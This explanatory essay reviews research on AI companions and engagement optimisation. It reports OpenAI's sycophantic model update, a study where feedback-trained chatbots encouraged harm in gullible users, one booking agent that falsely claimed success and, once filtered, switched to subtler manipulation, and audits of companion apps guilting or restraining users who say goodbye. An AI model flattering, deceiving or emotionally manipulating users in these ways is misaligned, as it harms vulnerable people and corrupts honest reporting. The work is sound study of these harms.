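By April, the company was also paying close attention to how many people returned to ChatGPT each day or week. Engineers made many candidate versions and chose a handful for A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

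The doubts came from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which tests each version by talking to it. Its members thought HH prolonged conversations too much and was too extravagant in its praise. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was "slightly off" but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees told the *Times* that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although avoiding it was part of the company's guidelines for the model and its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

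Managers chose to trust good metrics over a few people's impressions. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about unearned flattery. When one asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that, more seriously, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

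By Sunday, the company had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But that version, released in late March and known as GG, was also one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

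OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour or personality could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, was less validating, and some users protested that they had lost a friend.

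The public reaction is a reason to interpret the A/B test cautiously. People in the test liked HH, but the most vocal users hated it once everyone had it. The complainers may have been a minority, or flattery may please people in one reply and annoy them over a weekend. Either way, the average left out something important. OpenAI still found and reversed the mistake within days, partly because flattery about a cereal cafe is easy to spot and share. A companion that slowly encouraged a few people to withdraw from their friends would be much harder to notice.

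### When only a few users reward harm

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could produce that kind of hidden harm. Exposing real people to a manipulative chatbot would have been unethical, so the researchers had another language model play the users and judge each reply. They repeatedly retrained the chatbot on conversations with especially good or bad feedback. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training.

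In one task, simulated users told a therapy-style chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs, stealing or hurting someone. At first, all of them approved of replies that supported the plan. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging users and advising them on how to do it.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of users gullible. These users' background descriptions implied that they depended too much on the chatbot and were easily convinced, and they still rewarded encouragement. The other 98 percent were independent and gave more sensible feedback. The chatbot learned to identify gullible users from the conversation, even when the descriptions never called anyone gullible. It encouraged harmful behaviour in those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

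An A/B test could easily approve a model that harms a small group of gullible users. Suppose 98 percent of users like 80 percent of replies from both the old and the new version, while the gullible 2 percent like half of the old version's replies and all of the new one's. Overall approval rises from 79.4 to 80.4 percent, and the entire increase comes from the gullible users.

As one of two main remedies, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to three-quarters of the data, but this barely reduced the harm. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a company false confidence. When 2 percent of users were gullible, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, probably because those tests don't contain the cues that set off the harmful replies.

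The other remedy was to use a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but in one task it led the chatbot to replace lying with a different kind of manipulation. The chatbot tried to book travel and the booking failed. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded when trained without the filter. Filtering stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of the trip instead, which the second model was less likely to catch.

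The researchers built users' rewarding of harmful replies into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how many real users would do this. The therapy conversations were also only one exchange long, and the chatbots were small, though larger models of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. The results do support the claim that if a few users reward harmful replies and their conversations distinguish them from other users, a model trained on feedback can learn to identify them. Companions seem particularly exposed to this risk because people tell them so much about themselves, and many products store that information.

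### When approval is a good guide

Approval is still a useful signal. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that replies likely to get a heart were generally also more helpful, and they argue that paid experts may not share ordinary users' priorities. In Chai's experiment, avoiding replies that users rejected improved retention more than prolonging their chats did. A company that ignored such signals would probably make a worse product, and it would have to substitute its own judgment for its users'.

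User approval works best as a training signal when the user can tell right away whether a reply did its job. This is true of much of what people do with companions. Someone who asks for a joke knows whether it was funny, someone who wants help with an apology to her brother can tell whether the draft sounds like her, and a role-player is the best judge of whether a scene is exciting.

Approval is less reliable when a reply's consequences come later or fall on someone else. A woman who rates a companion's draft of an apology to her brother can't know yet whether he will forgive her. If a companion tells a man that his wife is manipulative, he may feel understood and give the reply a heart, but his wife doesn't get to rate it. The problem is hardest when a reply changes the judgment of the person rating it. A user who comes to believe that nobody else understands them has more reason to rate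 the companion highly next time.

Evidence from real users fits this distinction fairly well. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to examine more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, or to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. In a broader sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. But users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk at a higher rate than to conversations in general.

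Once the consequences were visible, users' approval fell if they recognised a mistake, but not if the mistake had changed what they thought was true. Some users came back to say they regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted for them, and these conversations got far fewer thumbs-up than average. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief rated their conversations better than average, and most of them still held the belief.

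These ratings are limited evidence because each one covers a whole conversation, only some users give them, and nobody saw how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to select from up to 32 candidate replies to each of 360 invented prompts. The selected replies were about as likely to encourage people to hand over their judgment as replies picked at random. A carefully built reward model may therefore avoid making the problem worse without doing much to fix it.

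Training on approval can even favour replies that do less to prolong the conversation. In one of the Meta examples, a user said they were having a bad day. The reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart left out the closing question and listed places to find support. A company shouldn't assume that users will dislike a suggestion to seek help elsewhere, though their reaction probably depends on how warmly the companion makes it.

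### Asking later

If user approval is a poor training signal mainly because people give it too early, a company could ask for it later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a version of this for chatbots that advise people on decisions. When users rate advice on the spot, they are partly rating how well they expect things to turn out, so a chatbot can score well by making them too optimistic. Under the proposal, a person or another language model plays the user, makes a decision, sees a simulated outcome and only then rates the advice.

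Simulated outcomes are plausible for a purchase, where the main question is whether the product has the features the buyer wanted. It would be much harder to simulate whether a sister will answer the phone, or what a bereaved person's friendships will be like in six months. For companions, asking real users after a delay seems more promising.

A company could ask users a week later whether a conversation had helped, or whether they were glad to have spent the evening that way. It could also show a user two possible replies to an old message, at a calm moment, and ask which they would rather have received. A user who felt that only the companion understood them might choose an affectionate reply at midnight but, the following Sunday, choose one that suggested calling someone. If they chose the affectionate reply both times, the company would have a better reason to send it than if they had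 only reacted with a heart that night.

Delayed ratings are hard to use for scoring single replies. After a week of chatting, nobody can say which of 300 messages made the difference, and Han and colleagues warn that reward models predict long-term signals such as retention less well than immediate reactions. Delayed ratings are more practical in the A/B test, where the company only has to compare averages. If it gave each version to 50,000 people and 5 percent answered a survey a month later, it would have 2,500 answers per version, enough to measure the difference on a yes-or-no question to within about 3 percentage points. The main drawback is the delay, which matters to a company that tests new models as often as Chai does.

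The survey would also have to reach people who had left. The woman who deleted Character.AI because she was seeing her friends again might have rated it excellent, while someone who deleted it in disgust might have rated it terrible. A survey inside the app would miss both and reach mostly people who had stayed, including those who wished they could stop using it.

OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction points in this direction, but the company didn't say how long it would wait or what it would ask. Asking users how satisfied they are after a month still measures approval, though it would probably catch the regretted message to an ex-partner, because the user would know by then how it went. It could miss someone whose companion had persuaded them that their friends were against them, since that person may be just as satisfied as before. To find such cases, a company would have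 to ask about the user's life as well as the product, for example how often they had seen friends that week and whether this had changed since they joined.

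## Keeping users from leaving: warmth, attachment and manipulation

Replies to goodbyes are a good place to look for a conflict between engagement and what users want. When a user says goodbye, the company knows at once that they want to stop, whereas it takes months to learn from surveys whether users are seeing less of their friends. In Kleinberg's model, this is the point where the user's reflective self wants to stop, so further messages probably do little for the user unless the companion had something worth staying for.

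### Telling warmth from manipulation

Warmth is friendliness that leaves users free to do what they were already going to do. Persuasion aims to change what they do by giving them a reason they can weigh. Manipulation changes what they do by exploiting an emotion, a false belief or a habit of politeness, and it would be much less effective if they saw how it worked. This definition of manipulation doesn't require intent, because a language model can produce a manipulative line that nobody at the company wrote or wanted.

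Suppose a user tells her AI companion that she is going to bed. "I enjoyed our talk, sleep well" is warm. It may be untrue, since the software may not enjoy anything, but it isn't a request to stay. "Do you want to set an alarm first? Your interview is at nine" is persuasion, because it gives its reason openly. "I'll suffer if you leave me" is manipulation, because it makes going to bed seem cruel and stops working if she realizes there is no good reason to think anyone will suffer.

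When a user says goodbye and the companion replies with a question, the question can reflect warmth, attachment or manipulation. "Shall we talk about the interview tomorrow?" is friendly, while "Why do you have to go?" makes the user justify leaving. To tell the difference, it helps to check whether the companion accepts the goodbye first and whether the question could wait until the next day.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companions, makes a similar distinction. It recommends that designers give companions a coherent and emotionally nuanced personality, but no jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves.

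Attachment is the bond a user comes to feel with a companion, and warmth alone can produce it. A user who finds it hard to leave may simply be fond of the companion. But a fond user also has more reason to care when the companion claims to be hurt.

### Six replies to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the main evidence on goodbyes. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching old conversations for 60 common expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". These expressions appeared in 23 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12 percent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a companion app for wellbeing. The share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in some of the longest.

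The researchers then sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. The apps' replies were real, but the users weren't. GPT-4o exchanged four messages with each companion before sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- **Premature exit** (34 percent of manipulative replies) suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
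- **Emotional neglect** (21 percent) implies that leaving will hurt the companion, as in "I exist solely for you".
- **Emotional pressure to respond** (20 percent) presses the user with questions.
- **Fear of missing out** (16 percent) hints at something the user will miss, such as a selfie the character has taken.
- **Physical or coercive restraint** (13 percent) implies that the user can't go without permission. In one example, the character grabs the user's arm.
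- **Ignoring the goodbye** (3 percent) means carrying on as if the user hadn't sent it.

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59 percent of goodbyes, Talkie to 57 percent, Replika to 31 percent, Character.AI to 26.5 percent, Chai to 13.5 percent and Flourish to none. The paper's headline average of 37 percent excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31 percent. Most conversations contain no goodbye, so if the 37 percent rate applied to the older conversations, roughly 4 to 9 percent of them would have ended with a manipulative reply.

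The figure also depends on what counts as manipulation. "You're leaving already?" may simply be a warm reply. Counting only emotional neglect and restraint, the two tactics hardest to mistake for politeness, leaves at most 13 percent of the five apps' replies to goodbyes. Even then, those replies came after only four exchanges with a new user.

Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit, and it sold no premium features at the time. De Freitas and colleagues had predicted that it would let users leave, and they take the result as support for the idea that a company's aims shape its product. But Flourish differs from the others in its purpose, ownership and income, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

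More surprisingly, Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though its maker had trained models specifically to prolong conversations. Training for engagement evidently doesn't always produce a companion that tries to keep users from leaving at the end of a conversation.

### Why people stay

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. Five used tactics from the audit, and the sixth wished the participant a calm and peaceful day. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. They didn't know the researchers would pay them for the extra time.

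All five tactics kept people longer. After the plain goodbye, participants sent an average of 0.23 more messages. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60, and the other four tactics produced between 0.93 and 1.59. The increase from 0.23 to 3.60 is more than 14 times the original average, which explains the widely repeated claim that manipulative goodbyes raise engagement "up to 14×". Even the most effective line kept people for only about 80 seconds longer, and their messages averaged fewer than five words.

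The researchers also asked participants how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out line. For every tactic, anger was linked to more messages and words but not to more time, which suggests short retorts more than real conversation. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect.

A reading of 250 of the continued conversations found similar results. Three-quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 percent answered politely, some reassuring Jessie as they left. Everyone who stayed after the fear-of-missing-out line showed curiosity. Jessie's attempts to restrain users provoked the most hostility, and a third of the replies to them objected.

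People reported these feelings after they had already stayed or left, so the evidence about why they stayed is weaker than the evidence that they did. A second experiment, with 1,160 people chosen to represent the US population, strengthens the case that enjoyment wasn't the reason. It compared only the plain goodbye and the fear-of-missing-out line. Both groups expected about the same enjoyment from continuing, roughly 57 out of 100, but curiosity was 15 to 18 points higher after the fear-of-missing-out line.

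The line worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, which suggests that it can work without attachment. But nobody becomes deeply attached to a chatbot in fifteen minutes, and emotional neglect might have much more effect on someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

Another limitation of the experiments is that the plain goodbye closed the conversation while the other replies left it open, and a person may wait to hear "one more thing" only because it would be odd not to. A fairer comparison would have included a friendly, unmanipulative question. Participants also had less reason to leave than ordinary users, because they said goodbye on the researchers' instructions rather than because they were tired or had somewhere to be.

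### What clinging costs the company

In the final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange in which a user of a fictional app said goodbye and received one of the same five replies or a neutral one. They rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, and whether its maker should be legally liable. The table shows these ratings, on a scale of 0 to 100, alongside what people did in the first experiment.

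| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to leave the app | Bad word of mouth | Perceived liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 | 58 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 | 64 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74* | 67* | 76* |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60* | 52* | 61 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 | 66* |
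| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70* | 62* | 76* |

An asterisk marks a rating with a statistically significant difference from the plain goodbye. People also thought the company deserved a lawsuit more after restraint (37) and emotional neglect (31) than after the plain goodbye (17).

Emotional neglect looks like a poor tactic for a company because it gained the fewest extra messages and did nearly the most harm to the company. Fear of missing out gained the most messages and did no measurable harm. The threat of losing users may discourage a company from having its characters beg, but not from using the tactic that keeps people longest. De Freitas said of these tactics in the Harvard Gazette article *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* that companies might consider "only using some of them rather than others".

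People may fail to recognise the subtler tactic. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people aren't very good at detecting manipulation through fear of missing out. However, participants in the final experiment rated all five tactics, including this one, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. De Freitas (2026), in the summary of a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people chatting when they suspect an intention to manipulate them. A tactic that works in the first week might therefore stop working by the tenth, after the promised "one more thing" has repeatedly turned out to be nothing.

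The study's figures are only a rough guide to real churn. Participants judged two lines from an app they had never used, while a subscriber who is fond of a character might forgive its begging or find it touching. The neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now", was also rather curt. A kinder goodbye might have made people more willing to keep the app, in which case the fear-of-missing-out line would lose users in a way this comparison doesn't show.

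### How characters help to sell

A companion app that uses manipulative goodbyes may also use its characters to sell subscriptions. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five apps available in the Irish and UK Google Play stores: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They started from a list of more than 130 apps and kept the most widely used ones that focused on simulated relationships and let users customise a character. This excluded some very large products, including Character.AI.

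One researcher recorded a scripted tour of each app, first registering and trying the free features, then buying a subscription, trying what it unlocked and following the steps to cancel. The whole team annotated the registration stage, and two people independently annotated the rest of each app before comparing notes. They looked for dark patterns, meaning designs that benefit the company at users' expense by steering their choices or shaping the information they get, whether or not anyone intended this.

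They recorded 276 dark patterns, between 50 and 63 in each app. Of these, 87 involved unclear, missing, delayed or false information, such as a claim of "infinite" memory. Another 100 concerned how the apps presented choices, often with a large button to subscribe and a small "X" to decline. The remaining 89 were harder to classify. HiWaifu, for example, played a full-screen video advertisement whenever the user opened a chat.

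The annotators disagreed about 12 percent of this last group, twice the average rate, partly because they weren't sure when ordinary marketing becomes manipulative. The totals describe what a new user encountered in November 2025. They depend on how many screens each app has and don't measure how many users the designs affected.

Many of these patterns are familiar from mobile games, but the use of the relationship itself is particular to companion apps. Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the character expresses pleasure when the user buys things for it. Paradot told the researcher that the character was forming memories, then asked for an upgrade when the researcher tried to read them. In Linky, Paradot and Replika, the relationship has levels, and reaching a new one can unlock features such as greater "intimacy".

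Rauh and colleagues also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them to stay and said it would miss them deeply. Replika's asked what made them want to cancel, and Linky's asked why they would do such a thing. HiWaifu's reply was slightly reproachful but ended with the character walking away. Paradot sent only a picture of the character looking blank. One reply per app is weak evidence of typical behaviour, but Nomi's is a clear case of emotional pressure on a customer deciding whether to keep paying.

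A companion app can have a humanlike character without manipulating users. In a small selection of Play Store reviews, users praised humanlike features more often than they complained about them. But Replika shows its character beside the price, which makes refusing to pay feel like letting the character down. The character could be just as affectionate in a chat without appearing there.

### Users who tried to leave

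A tour of an app can't show what happens after months of attachment. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about their romances with AI companions, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. The 16 may be the same people who took part in the researchers' earlier study.

One woman told her Replika that she was deleting the app because her exams were over and she no longer needed it. The farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. When she logged in again several years later, the companion said it had missed her very much. Another woman tried to end her relationship with a possessive character on Character.AI, and the character threatened to kill itself. This frightened her so much that she is wary of trying such a relationship again.

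Other companions made users feel obligated to them long before any goodbye. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and expressed doubt when she swore that she did. A man who used ChatGPT as a girlfriend told it that he was tired of studying. It replied that it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He dropped his complaint and asked what was wrong.

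The clearest link to income came from a woman whose companion would quarrel with her and block her. Winning him back used up her free messages quickly, and then she had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships for the product's benefit instead of the user's.

Like the earlier interviews, these accounts can't show how often such things happen, and the participants chose which chats to share. The researchers also count some fairly innocent lines as coaxing. One companion told a man to enjoy his day at school and said it wanted to hear about it that night. A friend might well say the same, and the line encourages him to come back without pressing him to stay.

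### Are the lines learned or designed?

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold on tightly to their users". But they studied users and chats rather than companies, and a language model could have learned these lines without anyone designing them, since people do plead with departing lovers, especially in fiction and online role-play. The character that threatened suicide was made by another user, who based it on a mentally ill character from a book. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the companions' goodbyes in their audit come from training or from developers' instructions.

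*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this objection. It tested ten general-purpose models that had been given a short description of a companion character but no extra training by a companion company. Another model played the user and tried to provoke 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, including manipulation and control but also hate speech. On average, the companions behaved harmfully in 10 percent of conversations with one exchange and 28 percent of those with seven. Because the test deliberately provoked harmful behaviour and didn't focus on goodbyes, these rates can't be compared with those in De Freitas's audit. But the test shows that a model playing a companion can treat users badly without a companion company training it to do so.

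The choice of tactics in the audit also looks more like imitation than careful design. The apps used emotional neglect more often than fear of missing out, but a company that had tested how profitable each tactic was would presumably use neglect rarely and fear of missing out often.

But even if a model learned the lines from human dialogue, the company could still have prevented them. Liao and colleagues found average rates of harmful behaviour ranging from 4 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43 percent for Qwen3-32B, and companies choose which model to use. Flourish's clean record also suggests that clingy lines are avoidable. Nor does learning from human dialogue explain the layout of a payment screen. At least 67 of the 171 humanlike features that Rauh and colleagues recorded were in the apps' interfaces, which someone had to build.

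A model may first learn clingy replies from human dialogue, and training on engagement may then make them more common, because users who stay to argue or ask questions send more messages. This could happen without anyone writing a manipulative line or even noticing one.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving an app and its underlying model the same character descriptions and goodbyes. If the underlying model responded to 20 percent of goodbyes by pressing the user to stay, and the app to 31 percent, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance with 200 goodbyes each. The company's training or instructions would then be the likely cause. Testing company-written and user-written characters separately would show how much of the behavior comes from users' own preference for possessive partners.

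Company records would reveal more about why characters plead with users who try to leave. Standing instructions might include how the model should handle a goodbye, and A/B test logs would show whether anyone had counted the messages users sent after saying goodbye. Engineers could also have the reward model score a plain farewell and a clinging one. If the clinging one scored higher, training was encouraging clinging, whether or not the company intended it. If characters pleaded more with people whose subscriptions were about to expire, imitation would be a poor explanation, because human dialogue wouldn't teach a model to link pleading to billing dates.

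Whether a model delays goodbyes because it imitates people or because the company selects models by how long users stay makes little difference to a user who is trying to leave. It may matter legally, because the European Union's AI Act prohibits some "purposefully manipulative" techniques, and it affects how to fix the problem. If the model is only imitating people, an instruction to accept goodbyes gracefully might be enough. If the company is selecting for longer stays, a model with that instruction could easily lose the next A/B test. In the experiment, people stayed for 16 seconds after a plain goodbye, compared with 98 seconds after a promise of one more thing.

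## What companion use does to wellbeing

In the farewell experiments, the most effective line kept people chatting for about 80 seconds longer, which is unlikely to have harmed any of them. Engagement and wellbeing conflict seriously only if companion use leaves at least some people worse off over weeks or months. The harm could come from spending more time with a companion, or from a more engaging companion being worse for them even in the same amount of time. The difference matters because a company could limit use or change a character's manner without doing both.

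The effect on wellbeing also depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. An evening with an AI companion may be better than an evening alone with nothing to do and worse than an evening with a friend. Some studies that seem to contradict each other have compared companion use with different alternatives.

### Fifteen minutes of company

The clearest evidence of benefit comes from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They randomly assigned people recruited online to spend 15 minutes doing nothing, watching YouTube, texting another participant or talking to an earlier version of Jessie, the companion in the farewell experiments. They told another group that Jessie was a person, and analysed only those who believed it. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and just after.

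| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| AI companion posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Jessie reduced loneliness about as much as another person did, but the groups were small. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the margin of error on the difference between Jessie and the person is about 7 points, as large as the effect. By the same calculation, Jessie almost certainly reduced loneliness more than doing nothing did, but its advantage over YouTube could be due to chance. The other person was a stranger paid to text, so the result doesn't show that Jessie is as good as a friend.

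The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, most of them for a wrong answer to a confusing question about the survey. The results held when they put those people back in.

In a later experiment, 314 people completed seven days of talking to an improved Jessie for 15 minutes a day. De Freitas and colleagues report that Jessie consistently reduced loneliness over the week. About 23 percent of those assigned to talk to Jessie dropped out, compared with 14 percent of a group that only answered a daily question about loneliness, perhaps because talking took much longer. Ratings taken just before and after a conversation are good evidence of relief, but they can't show whether someone will be less lonely next month.

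Warmth seems to account for much of the relief from loneliness. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a version of the chatbot built to be useless had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect, and a friendly, empathetic one had the largest. This complicates any plan to protect users by making companions colder, because the warmth that may encourage people to stay also comforts them.

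### Two weeks with a chatbot or a stranger

First-year university students have many potential friends nearby, so they have a better alternative to a chatbot than watching YouTube. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had students text every day with a very supportive chatbot, text with a randomly chosen fellow student, or write in a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot eased negative moods, but that after two weeks only the students who had texted another student were less lonely.

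The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners. But students were more likely to offer support in return when they were talking to a person, and Li suggests that people need to give care as well as receive it. Students with a human partner were also the most likely to keep texting after the study ended. A stranger who becomes a friend can also introduce them to other friends, which a chatbot doesn't do.

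The comparison may have favoured the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on attachment to companions, points out that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it isn't clear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The experiment still shows how a companion can relieve a bad mood without making someone less lonely over time, though it doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone lonelier.

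### A month of daily conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab to test whether the design of a conversation affects users' wellbeing. The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for about five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group combined one of three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Four of the eleven researchers worked at OpenAI.

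None of the conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. Fang and colleagues reported some differences between the groups in the first version of the paper, but not in the revised one. With about 327 people for each way of talking, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it couldn't show whether chatbots in general help or harm.

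The most widely repeated finding from this trial is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes on all four measures. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so this evidence is observational, even though the rest of the trial is an experiment. People who were already becoming lonelier may have talked to the chatbot for longer.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The group assigned to talk to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate dinner alone more often.

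Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that, in a study of 12,365 people, those assigned to talk to AI enjoyed the conversations but spent less time with friends and family. Approval and wellbeing apparently moved in opposite directions in the same people, as might happen when a product is pleasant to use but crowds out something better.

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* provides the strongest evidence so far that more use can make people worse off, because random assignment rules out lonelier people choosing to talk more as the explanation. But a sample that large can detect an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations, so the harm could be consistent across measures and still too small for most people to notice. It is a working paper, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment.

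The harm may have come from having to discuss something personal every day, rather than from the AI, because this may make people dwell on problems they would otherwise have forgotten. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, told Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out or call someone. If so, a daily diary might have had a similar effect. A group assigned to write one would have helped separate the effect of dwelling on problems from any added effect of doing so with a chatbot.

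People who choose a companion may also respond differently from people whom a researcher has asked to use one. Someone with a full social life who is assigned to confide in ChatGPT every evening could lose time with other people and perhaps gain little. Someone who is housebound has less of that time to lose.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

The French researchers changed how much people used AI. Kirk and colleagues kept the amount of use roughly constant and changed how warm the chatbot was, which makes their trial a better test of whether an engaging design does harm in itself. They also tracked both liking something and wanting more of it. These reactions usually go together, but in addictions people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

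People liked the warm versions less as time went on. In the first conversation, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warmth and grown to like the cold versions. A company that tested for only a day would see a gap of about 11 points and could overestimate how much its users will value a warm companion a month later.

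Wanting didn't fade in the same way. Each week the researchers measured separation distress, meaning how sad people felt when conversations ended. It was 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Excitement also wears off in a good friendship, but friends usually feel better understood as they grow closer.

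At the end of the month, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. Their odds of doing this were about twice those of people in a separate trial who had talked to the chatbot only once, a month earlier. Politeness alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials. Many people who used the coldest version also said goodbye, so a goodbye isn't a reliable sign that warmth has created a bond.

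The 23 percent of people who became sadder at parting while liking the chatbot less are weaker evidence of dependence than they may seem. Separation distress rose for 68 percent of people and liking fell for 41 percent, so if the two changes were unrelated, 28 percent (0.68 × 0.41) would still show both. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. A warm chatbot combined with emotional conversations, as is typical of companion products, caused one more person in every 11 to show both changes than a cold chatbot with political conversations did.

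Commercial models are already close to the level of warmth that creates the most attachment. On Kirk and colleagues' scale, the model they used scores 0 when unmodified and 1 at its warmest. Attachment peaked at 0.5. When they tested 100 existing models, the typical one released in 2025 scored about 0.3, and models had been getting warmer since 2023.

But this stronger attachment didn't come with worse wellbeing on average. The estimated effect of a warm chatbot on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. Time spent for no lasting benefit hardly matters at five to ten minutes a day, but it would matter a great deal at three hours a day.

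The trial's findings on emotional conversations also differ from those of the French experiment. People who had these conversations ended the month about as well off as people who had talked to the chatbot only once. This suggests that they did slightly worse than the politics group because they missed out on a benefit, rather than because the conversations harmed them directly. But the margin of error allows for a loss of up to 0.04 standard deviations, which the French experiment might just have been large enough to detect. The French participants could also talk for as long as they liked and at weekends, so they may have given up more time with other people.

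### People who chose their own companions

Trials like these provide little evidence about someone who has spent two years with the same character. To learn about such long-term use, researchers have to study people who already use companions, and accept that these people differ from everyone else in other ways.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a Stanford study that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026, surveyed 1,131 active Character.AI users and obtained chat histories from 237 of them. These histories contained almost 465,000 messages in 4,664 sessions, or about 100 messages per session, far more than in any of the experiments.

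Overall, people who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher wellbeing. But those who used it for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively or told the characters a lot about themselves. Time spent on the app is therefore a poor warning sign on its own, since a role-player and a lonely person may both send hundreds of messages a day. A company looking for users at risk would need to know what they use the product for.

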